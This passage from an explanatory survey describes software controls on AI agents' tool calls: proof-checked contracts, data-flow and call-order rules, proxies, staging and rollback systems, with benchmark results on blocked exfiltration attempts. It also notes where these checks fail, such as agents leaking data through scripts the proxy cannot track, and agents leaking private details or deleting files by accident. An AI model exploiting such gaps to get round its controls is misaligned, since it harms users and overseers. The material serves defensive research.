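A contract can also specify what a formal proof must show. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which the parties first agree on constraints, such as a travel budget of 2,000 euros. Each tool has a model that covers every state a call might pass through. Before making a call, the agent has to supply a proof that all of those states satisfy the constraints, and a checking program runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, while the program only has to check it, which is easy.

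Anyone drawing up such a contract can restrict a tool by adding a precondition to its model. Write D(i, s, s′) if a call with input i that starts in state s might reach state s′. The restricted version is:

```
D_restricted(i, s, s′)  =  Pre(i, s)  and  D(i, s, s′)
```

The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome. If the precondition Pre is false, the model allows none, so no valid proof exists and the call can't run. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent can't collect its 300-euro fee until it proves that the hotel bookings and the visa are complete. A similar precondition could stop an agent from emailing the guests before it has looked up the current room.

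This system avoids ToolGate's problem with payments because it checks each call before running it. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout the task for any agent, including a malicious one. Their result assumes, among other things, that each tool's model includes everything the real tool can do and any relevant changes others make during the call. If the model of a booking tool leaves out a fee, the agent can supply a valid proof and still exceed the budget.

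A model that includes too many possible changes by a tool is safe but may be useless. If an unrestricted shell can reach the payment service, an agent could never prove that a command preserves the budget, so it could never use the shell. To be usable, the shell would need restrictions imposed from outside and a model that reflects them.

### Predictions instead of contracts

A system can also try to predict effects without a written contract. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict where an agent's tool use may lead. The system withholds tools that seem likely to give the agent dangerous capabilities, and it intervenes if an immediate danger appears. The researchers report that it reduced risk while preserving the agents' usefulness on three sets of tests, including ToolEmu.

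Prediction is attractive for shells and other tools that no short contract describes, because the system can consider each command in its context. It also removes the need to write a contract for each tool. But it offers no guarantee, and a learned model is least reliable for effects unlike those in its training data. The ToolEmu result is weak evidence on this point because a language model makes up the tools' replies. Predicting the likely consequences of a plausible tool is easier than predicting that a particular calendar will move a meeting to Room 7 without reporting the change.

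## Can rules on data flow and call order stop bad sequences?

A contract describes one tool, but a company can also write rules about sequences of calls. One rule might keep customer records out of outgoing email, and another might require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. Software outside the model checks each call against the rules before running it.

Doshi and colleagues develop both kinds of rule from the case of the agent that told a user's coworkers about a medical appointment. The agent resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. The user adds a medical appointment at noon tomorrow, which conflicts with a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the coworkers about the change and mentions the appointment, even though no attacker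 is involved and all the tools work.

### From a possible loss to a rule

The researchers adapt a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which safety engineers use in aviation. It looks for hazards in how parts interact, not only in parts that break. For the calendar agent, it works like this:

1. List the people the agent affects, here the user and the other people at the meeting.
2. List what they value, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could lose it through a leak. The others value timely news and could hear about a change too late.
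3. Find behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
4. Decide which losses are worth preventing, and write a requirement for each. Emails should contain only essential details unless the user authorizes more, and the agent should promptly tell attendees about every change.
5. Turn each requirement into a rule that software can check.

The last step produces one rule about data flow and one about order:

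- **Data flow:** Event details are private to non-attendees, and anything derived from them is at least as private. An email must exclude data that is private to its recipient.
- **Order:** One email to each attendee must directly follow every `update_event` call.

The first rule is an example of *information flow control*. Software attaches labels such as "private" to data, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them wherever data leaves the system. Ordinary access control decides only whether the agent may read the calendar, while information flow control also limits what it can do with the contents afterwards.

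Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of enforcement:

| Kind | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses a call | An email containing details private to the recipient |
| Mustlist | Requires a further call | An email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | Runs a call without asking | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | An email that may need to include private information |

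Users then get a prompt only in doubtful cases, so they may read it more carefully. But the two calendar rules can conflict. Once the appointment is in the model's context, the software may block the email that the order rule requires. The software could ask the user, or hide unrelated events from the model before the model writes the email.

To test the rules, the researchers described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a modelling language with a program that searches for counterexamples. The program tried every sequence up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found one that put private data in an outside email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. The rules therefore work for short sequences in the Alloy model, but a deployed system could still fail on a longer sequence or because a real tool does something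 the model leaves out. The researchers had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

### Permissions that shrink as data moves

*ChainCaps* describes a working system for data-flow rules. Its software is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers and intercepts every call. Each value, such as the contents of a file, carries a list of permitted destinations. When tool t produces a value y from the inputs x₁ to xₖ, the new list is:

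```
B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)
```

B is the list of destinations a value may be sent to, and Pass(t) is the list of destinations that tool t's output may ever be sent to. The result can therefore go only to destinations that the tool and all the inputs allow.

Suppose an agent summarizes a confidential salary file and a public news page, using a tool that adds no restrictions of its own:

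```
salary file:   {show to user}
news page:     {show to user, send over the web}
summary:       {show to user}
```

The agent can show the summary to the user, but the proxy blocks any attempt to send it out. Since the lists can only shrink, no chain of calls can send data to a destination that one of the data's sources didn't permit. The exception is *declassification*, a deliberate decision to relax a restriction. In ChainCaps, this requires a signed token that works once and only for that request.

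A list of destinations can express more than a label such as "secret". Four possible destinations give 16 different lists, so a system with one label per value would need 16 labels to make the same distinctions.

The researchers ran five models on 82 tasks, 56 of which involved an attempt to send restricted data to a forbidden destination or use it for a forbidden action. ChainCaps cut the success rate of these attempts from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. Agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. The tasks focus on dangerous combinations, so the rates without ChainCaps aren't estimates of how often agents leak data in ordinary use.

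The guarantee also depends on someone correctly describing each tool in a *manifest*, a file that lists what the tool reads and where its output may go. The data must move explicitly and through the proxy as well. Some of the remaining failures occurred when an agent wrote a script to run later or passed data between shell commands, where the proxy couldn't track the data.

### Rules about order

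Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system with its own language for ordering rules. One of their examples is a shop whose agent must identify a customer before opening an order. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id),
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email),
  output(f) != "Error: user not found"
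    and state(order_belongs_to(order_id)) == output(f)
)
```

Before opening an order, the agent must have made a call f that found a customer, and that customer must own the order. The `state` term runs a function, supplied by the tool's developer, that looks up the owner in the shop's records. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic:

```
∀t:  call(t) = get_order_details
       ⇒  ∃t′ < t:  call(t′) = find_user_id_by_email  and  φ(t′, t)
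```

In words, for every step t that opens an order, there is an earlier step t′ that looks up a customer, and the two steps satisfy the conditions φ.

Agent-C enforces the rules while the model is generating a call. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier ones, and a solver checks whether any continuation could still satisfy every rule. If none could, Agent-C discards the call before it runs and has the model try again. With an open model, it can regenerate from the start of the function name. Commercial models don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call.

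A similar rule could have prevented the file loss in Gupta's account of Gemini CLI by requiring a successful `mkdir` before any `move` into the new folder.

Rules about what must happen later are harder to enforce, because software can block a call but can't make the model choose a particular one. If the agent tries to finish without sending a required email, Agent-C can only end the run with an error. Agent-C's rule language also can't refer to the very next call, so it couldn't express "directly" in the calendar's order rule.

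Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the shop and airline tasks in τ-bench. Each cell in the table gives the result without Agent-C and then with it. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model and setting | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
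| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

Agent-C's perfect scores are largely a result of its design, which blocks any call that breaks a rule. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, and probably happened because a blocked call gave the model a chance to choose a better one. But agents still failed most of the airline tasks, so following the rules is not enough to do the job well.

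The checks also slow the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it. Writing the rules may be less of an obstacle, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into rules that worked as well as the handwritten ones in a test with a small model. However, the shop already had a clear written policy, which many companies lack.

### Rules about combinations

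*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) combines data flow and call order in one rule. The system collects facts about each tool from its description, its behaviour in tests and, where available, its code. It then applies logical rules to these facts when deciding whether to admit a tool and again when an agent uses it.

In their main example, an agent reads customer records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools are harmless, and the task permits both calls. ToolGuardian blocks the sequence because of a rule like this:

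```
block the workflow if
    one call reads sensitive data
    and a later call updates an external service
    and no exception permits this flow
```

The rule doesn't depend on what the update contains, so it would also block an update unrelated to the database unless somebody had written an exception.

ToolGuardian made the right decision in all 20 test scenarios, eight of which had several steps. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations from a version written in ordinary code, it wrongly allowed four of those eight scenarios. They designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software does what they intended. At the admission stage, the version with the most detailed evidence rejected two of eight harmless tools and restricted the other six.

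The 2026 paper *Unsafe Only in Combination* also targets dangerous combinations, including the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Its defence, CAPSPLIT-IB, represents each unsafe combination as a *hyperedge*, a link that can join three or more capabilities. When a proposed call would complete such a combination, CAPSPLIT-IB searches for the least disruptive change that makes the call safe. This could preserve more useful work than refusing the call.

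The paper also introduces CCL-Bench, which turns existing security tests into matched versions with different combinations of capabilities to estimate how much risk comes from the combination itself. Across three sets of tests, CAPSPLIT-IB reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%. The result is encouraging for security, but it provides little evidence about accidents like the appointment email, where nobody is trying to make the agent misbehave.

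### Who supplies the labels?

All these systems need someone to state which data is private and which tools can send it out. MCP's optional annotations don't cover confidentiality. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to have labels stating its capabilities, how confidential its data is and how far its output can be trusted. For public tools, a company would also need trusted suppliers or independent certification.

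Label quality makes a large difference. In a separate *ChainCaps* test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack and let every harmless task finish. Manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks. Naive manifests blocked 27.3% and also stopped half of the harmless tasks.

Even labels that are mostly right can leave a gap. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, considers a set of tools with M private sources of data. If each source independently has probability p of a label that wrongly lets its data out, the chance of at least one such label is:

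```
1 − (1 − p)^M
```

With an 8% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong label is 22% for three sources and 99% for 60. Yet in a test that tries to leak data from each source, the system blocks about 92% of attempts in both cases. Errors by the same author tend to cluster, which makes it more likely that an author gets every label right. With the clustering Karunanithi measured, the chance of at least one wrong label among 60 sources falls to roughly 35–50%.

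Karunanithi then asked 15 models to label 114 real tools from four MCP servers. On average, their labels blocked 89% of attempted leaks, but nine of the models left at least one path open. That number fell to six when the models also had a written policy to follow. Most of the models were small. With the policy, the three leading models made only one mistake in 279 decisions, but that mistake opened a path. An agent may never use an open path and leak data, but a company that wants a guarantee needs every label to be right, which a good average score can't show.

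### What happens when the model paraphrases?

Suppose a calendar entry reads "dermatology, 12–1 pm" and the agent emails a colleague that the user is "seeing a skin doctor at noon". A filter that matches the original words would miss this. ChainCaps treats anything the model writes as possibly derived from anything in its context, so the restrictions on the calendar entry also apply to the email, whatever its wording. Without this rule, the share of attacks the system blocked was seven percentage points lower.

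Software can also trace data by comparing meanings. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches an agent's log for data that reached a sensitive call in a different form. In 400 scenarios that the researchers wrote, it found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score on these two measures was 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES, an earlier system that relies on labels and known paths between tools. NeuroTaint works after the run, so it can reveal a leak but not prevent one.

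*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its software lists every private record that might have influenced a message, then gives the full records to a checker before the message goes out. The checker is then more likely to recognize a paraphrase of a record than if it had only the message. The checker can also let harmless messages through, but the protection depends on its judgement.

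Data can also affect a call without appearing in it. If an agent reads a medical note and cancels a colleague's meetings for six weeks, the cancellations may contain nothing from the note, but people could still guess the reason. ChainCaps does not claim to stop such leaks. Cai and colleagues look for them by replacing the source with neutral text and testing whether the agent would still make the call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating the influence of different inputs on a model as an unsolved research problem.

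### How much useful work do the rules block?

Assuming that everything in the context is private can make an agent useless. The calendar agent has to list events to find a conflict and then email people about the change. Doshi and colleagues mention, as a conservative option, a rule against sending email after listing events. This rule would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from notifying anyone.

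*Label creep* is the problem that an agent's context picks up restrictions as it works and never loses them, so the agent can do less and less. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents that shared tasks of up to 20 tool calls. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Dividing the work among more agents reduced this share, because each agent's context contained less. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few specific agents also helped. But labels still spread even when every agent could pass data directly to the agent that needed it, so the researchers conclude that systems also need declassification.

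The simulation shows how labels spread but not how much work a company would lose, because it used no language models or real tasks, and a system wouldn't necessarily block every call with a sensitive label. *ChainCaps* gives more direct evidence, reporting that the proxy wrongly intervened in 45% of a set of difficult but harmless cases. Resetting the context's restrictions at the start of each task reduced this to 20%. The much better results in the main test suggest that the rate of wrong interventions depends heavily on the kind of work.

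A fixed email template would be a simple form of declassification for the calendar agent. Ordinary code could fill in the meeting's title, time and place, so the model couldn't add the reason for the change. This would probably work well for routine notices, but not for negotiating a new time, which is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

### Errors that a permitted sequence can still contain

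In the earlier meeting-room mix-up, the agent followed both calendar rules. It emailed only the attendees, included only details they were entitled to know, and sent the email directly after moving the meeting. The email was wrong because the move had also changed the room. Another rule could make the agent reread the event before writing to anyone, but a developer probably wouldn't add it without knowing that the tool can change the room. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that it's the right one.

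Rules about calls also can't establish what a call changed. If a payment call times out, a rule against paying the same invoice twice would prevent a double charge but could leave the invoice unpaid, so the rule must be paired with a reliable way to look up the payment.

Spending limits also require information about the state. The data-flow rules above cover where information goes, not how much an agent has spent. Agent-C could enforce a budget if a developer supplied a function that returned the amount left. However, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the state of the tools, so two agents that checked the same budget at the same time could still overspend it. To prevent this, the service that holds the budget would have to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step.

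## Can effects be held back, checked and undone?

Rules on data flow and call order determine whether each call may run. Software can also let an agent work through a whole task, then check the effects together before making them permanent. Databases have worked this way for decades, and several research systems from 2026 adapt the method to agents. The main difficulty is that an agent's host usually doesn't control the airline, the calendar service or the recipient's inbox, whereas a database controls the records it changes.

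### Transactions and sagas

A bank that moves 100 euros from a customer's savings to her current account has to lower one balance and raise the other. If the computer crashed between the two steps, the money would vanish. The database therefore treats both steps as one transaction, which can end in only two ways. It can *commit*, which makes all the changes permanent, or *roll back*, which removes them all. Transactions traditionally come with four guarantees, known by their initials as ACID:

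| Guarantee | Meaning | For the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All the changes take effect, or none do | The bank never lowers one balance without raising the other |
| Consistency | The result obeys the database's rules | Neither balance falls below zero |
| Isolation | Transactions that run at the same time don't disturb each other | No other transaction sees the money missing from both accounts |
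| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | The new balances are still there after a restart |

Isolation becomes expensive when a transaction is slow, because the database may have to lock the records until it ends. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, looked for a way to stop long transactions, which can last hours or days, from holding up short ones. Their solution, a *saga*, splits the long transaction into a sequence of short ones that each commit immediately. If a later step fails, the system can't roll back the earlier ones, so it runs a compensating transaction for each, usually in reverse order:

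```
book flight -> book hotel -> book car (fails) -> cancel hotel -> cancel flight
```

A saga gives up isolation, since other people can see the flight and hotel bookings before the saga finishes. It also needs a working compensation for every step. A compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can itself fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. Running one doesn't require a language model, though. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Leymann and colleagues (2026) use ordinary software to run compensations from a log of the agent's calls. On complex problems, this was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and tokens than leaving recovery to the model.

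Neither approach can undo a sent email. Rollback works because the database keeps the old values and can hide the new ones until the transaction commits, but a mail server delivers the message and the recipient can read it at once. A saga could send a second email asking the recipient to ignore the first, but the recipient would still know what the first one said. It is safer to send the email only after the rest of the task has passed its checks. Holding an effect back like this is called *staging*.

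### Checking a task before anything leaves

Staging is easiest when the whole task takes place in files that the host can copy. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) reinterprets the ACID guarantees for agents and applies them to an agent that analyses data. The agent explores the data, runs its code and checks the result. If the check fails, it discards the changed files and removes the failed attempt from its context. On 104 data tasks, it scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model, but it needed 22.8 coding steps per task, compared with 9.4 for Claude Code. In one group of tasks, keeping the failed attempts lowered its score from 90.0% to 78.3%. The tasks only required analysing files, so the results provide little evidence about actions such as sending emails or making bookings.

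Cordon, a system by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, also covers effects outside the computer. In their main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key. It summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to colleagues on Slack, a workplace chat service. Cordon handles the task like this:

1. It applies file changes to a *shadow* version of the folder. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else can.
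2. It puts the Slack message in an *outbox*, a list of actions waiting for release.
3. It records which results each change and message came from. Here, the message came from the summary, which came from the logs.
4. At the end, it checks everything together. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes to the real folder and releases the message. Otherwise, it discards both.

The rule for the last step is:

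```
commit(T)  ⇒  valid(T, Cₜ)  ∧  staged(E)  ∧  recoverable(W, D)
```

T is the task, E is its outside effects, and W and D are its local writes and deletions. Cₜ is the set of constraints at the time of the check, which covers what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the system's policy. Cordon can commit only if the task satisfies these constraints, the outside effects are still waiting, and the local changes can still be undone. In the outage example, the first condition fails because the message came from logs containing a key. If the message had already been sent, the second condition would also fail, and the check would be too late to prevent a leak.

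The researchers wrote 45 workflows, each leading to a forbidden effect, such as sending a secret out or deleting too many files. Without protection, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro caused the effect in all 45. Nine existing kinds of defence, each tried on five of the workflows, stopped 14 effects in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon, which checks the whole task, stopped all 45. This shows that such checks can catch what narrower ones miss, but the perfect score is less impressive because the same team wrote the workflows and built Cordon. Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. The success rate on part of τ-bench was 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it.

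When the user approved every risky action, the average workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, including the wait for approval. When the user rejected them, it took 23.6 seconds because the task ended early. In a separate test of undoing failed steps, Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds and left no stray changes. A standard Git command for restoring files left a median of 73 differences, partly because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking.

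Cordon can undo only the changes it can observe. If a plugin makes changes that Cordon can't observe, Cordon can either block the plugin or record that it may be unable to reverse them.

### Work that depends on unfinished work

To save time, an agent might try two itineraries in parallel and keep the better one. Such work is *speculative*, because the host will discard some of it. But other work may already rely on the discarded part, as when the invitations in the earlier example named a room from an abandoned branch. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) designed *Atomix* to prevent this.

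Atomix treats each itinerary as a transaction with a number that gives its place in a fixed order. It records every resource the transaction reads or changes. When all the calls have returned, the host *seals* this list, and nothing can join it afterwards. A sealed transaction T can commit only if:

```
frontier(r) ≥ e(T)    for every resource r that T read or changed
```

Here e(T) is T's number. Each resource has a frontier, a marker that the host moves up to a number only after every lower-numbered transaction using that resource has finished. T therefore waits for earlier work on the same resources but not for unrelated work. When itineraries compete, the host moves the marker only after choosing one and cleaning up the others.

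Suppose transaction 7 cancels a customer's order, while transaction 8 changes the order's delivery address and prepares a confirmation email. Both read version 3 of the order. Transaction 8 waits for transaction 7, which commits and produces version 4. Atomix then detects that transaction 8 read an outdated version, discards the email before it is sent, and lets the agent try again.

How Atomix treats an effect depends on whether it can delay or reverse it:

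| Effect | Example | While the task runs | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Write a local file | Atomix holds the change | Atomix discards the change |
| Reversible | Reserve a hotel room | The call runs immediately | Atomix cancels the room |
| Irreversible | Send an email | Atomix holds the call and returns "queued" | Atomix discards the call |

To test recovery, the researchers ran an agent using GPT-4.1 in τ-bench's shop and made calls fail with a probability of 30%. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of 30 runs without leaving duplicates or other residue, close to its 60% in a small test without faults. With six alternatives, including a saga and a version with no protection, it completed between 0% and 7%. But returning to a checkpoint and repeating the calls worked about as well as Atomix, at 53%.

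In 500 trials, a task failed or the host abandoned it when an email, which can't be unsent, was due to go out. Atomix sent none of these emails, the checkpoint method sent 200 and the saga sent 400. Two other methods that held emails back also sent none, so the benefit comes from staging, not Atomix in particular. Atomix needed about 17 lines of code for each tool, compared with 30 to 50 for the other two. It added under 8 microseconds per step, which is negligible next to a typical tool call. However, an email still has to wait for the rest of the task.

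These methods all depend on correct descriptions of the tools. When the researchers labelled the email tool with the wrong class, 300 of the 500 emails went out. In another test, footprints that left out resources led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials, while footprints that included too much caused extra waiting but no conflicts.

### Writing the undo before the call

Some effects can't wait. An agent repairing a live group of servers has to apply a change to find out whether it works, so if the host held the change back, the agent would have nothing to observe. CoAgent, by Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, therefore lets most changes take effect immediately but requires each tool to come with a way to reverse them. A tool has three parts, shown here for deleting a database called `foo`:

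```
prepare:   save the structure and rows of foo in a temporary folder
execute:   DROP DATABASE foo
reverse:   rebuild foo from the saved copy
```

The preparation has to come first because the deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it. CoAgent empties the temporary folder when the agent's work commits, so the deletion can be undone only until then. The third part can restore only what the first part saved. If a version of `move_event` saved the meeting's time but not its room, reversing the call would leave the meeting in the wrong room.

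An external email or a payment can't be undone. CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order when they start and blocks an irreversible call until every earlier agent has committed. It then notifies the waiting agent that it may go ahead. This keeps the email from relying on another agent's unfinished work, but it doesn't check whether the email is correct. An agent working alone has no earlier agents to wait for, so its email would go out immediately.

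For reversible conflicts, CoAgent notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the model decides what to redo. In one test, an agent copied a faulty setting from a service just before another agent repaired it. Once notified, the first agent corrected only that setting and kept the rest of its work. The two agents finished in 33 seconds, compared with 50 when they worked one after the other.

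The full test used DeepSeek V4 Flash on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials each. Agents that ran at the same time without coordination got an acceptable result in only 13% of trials. Compared with running the agents one after the other, CoAgent came within about 5% of the accuracy, was 1.4 times as fast and used 15% more tokens. The remaining errors occurred when an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. Locking was barely faster than running the agents in turn, and restarting an agent after each conflict was slower.

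### Pricing the trip before buying it

None of these systems would automatically fix the trip example, in which a non-refundable flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 exceed a budget of 1,500. Atomix would normally make both reservations and cancel them if the task failed, but cancelling wouldn't recover the price of the flight. If Atomix held back both bookings instead, the agent would receive two "queued" replies, and the budget check would have no prices to add up unless they were already known.

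The check needs tools that can state a price without making a purchase:

```
quote_flight()  -> 900, nothing booked
quote_hotel()   -> 700, nothing booked
check:  900 + 700 = 1600 > 1500    fails
```

The check fails before the agent buys anything, so there is nothing to cancel. Suppose the agent then finds a hotel for 550 euros. A quoted price can change before the purchase, so the agent asks for a *hold*, which reserves the seat or room at a fixed price for a limited time:

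```
hold_flight()   -> 900, expires at 18:00
hold_hotel()    -> 550, expires at 20:00
check:  900 + 550 = 1450 <= 1500   passes
confirm hotel   (refundable)
confirm flight  (non-refundable)
```

If the user hasn't approved the trip by 18:00, the flight hold expires, and the traveller owes nothing if the hold was free. The order of the two confirmations matters because a host can't make purchases from separate companies take effect as a single unit. The agent confirms the hotel first. If that fails, it hasn't yet bought the flight, and if the flight confirmation then fails, it can cancel the hotel. Confirming the flight first could leave the traveller with a useless ticket.

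Someone also has to write the budget check. Atomix can run such checks just before a transaction commits but doesn't supply them. In a test with 22 transactions that broke a task's rules, Atomix committed all 22 without a check and none with one.

### When there is nothing to hold

Many tools offer neither quotes nor holds. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services should make changes tentative until the caller confirms them, or let the caller compensate for them. It also proposes that services accept an identifier for the whole task, so they can revert all its effects together. This would help agents, but an airline has a commercial reason to limit free holds, since nobody else can buy a seat while an agent is holding it.

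*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't make up for missing features like these, because how hard an action is to undo depends on the tool. This is true of each undo, but a better model may make fewer mistakes that need undoing.

The gap is probably large. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that weren't read-only, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts and far from settled. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with suggestions from an AI system, he agreed with 75 labels and chose a less reversible class for another 67.

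Staging also can't help in a negotiation, where an agent learns the seller's answer only by sending an offer. Software can still check that the buyer could afford every outcome. For example, if the agent makes offers to three sellers at once, the total should fit the budget, because all three might accept.

Undoing an effect also doesn't undo other people's reactions to it, as with the supplier who had already bought materials when the order was withdrawn. Trofimov and Novikov find that none of Atomix, Cordon and CoAgent controls such reactions.

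### What compensation restores

Garcia-Molina and Salem wrote that compensating transactions "amend a partial execution", which is weaker than restoring the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi list three requirements for exact restoration: somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first requirement.

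Cancelling a hotel booking for a 30-euro fee doesn't restore the earlier state, but the traveller may find the result acceptable. The host can't infer this from the existence of a cancellation tool. Someone has to decide in advance how much the agent may lose, and that amount should count towards the budget.

Returning to exactly the earlier state can even be the wrong goal if other people have been working in the meantime. Write T for the agent's change, B for a colleague's later change and C for the compensation. The desired result is usually:

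```
T; B; C  =  B
```

Undoing an agent's change should leave a colleague's later work in place, but restoring a copy saved before the agent's change erases both. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the whole file removed the colleague's later work. Comparing the saved, edited and current versions preserved the colleague's changes if they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look just as it had before the agent started, but the new row was lost.

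Users can therefore expect too much of an undo button. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that previews an undo and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. The preview can include only effects that the system knows about, and the compensation may have side effects of its own. If an agent calls `move_event` again to return the budget meeting to Thursday, and someone has since booked Room 4 for that time, the function will choose another room and report only "Event moved".
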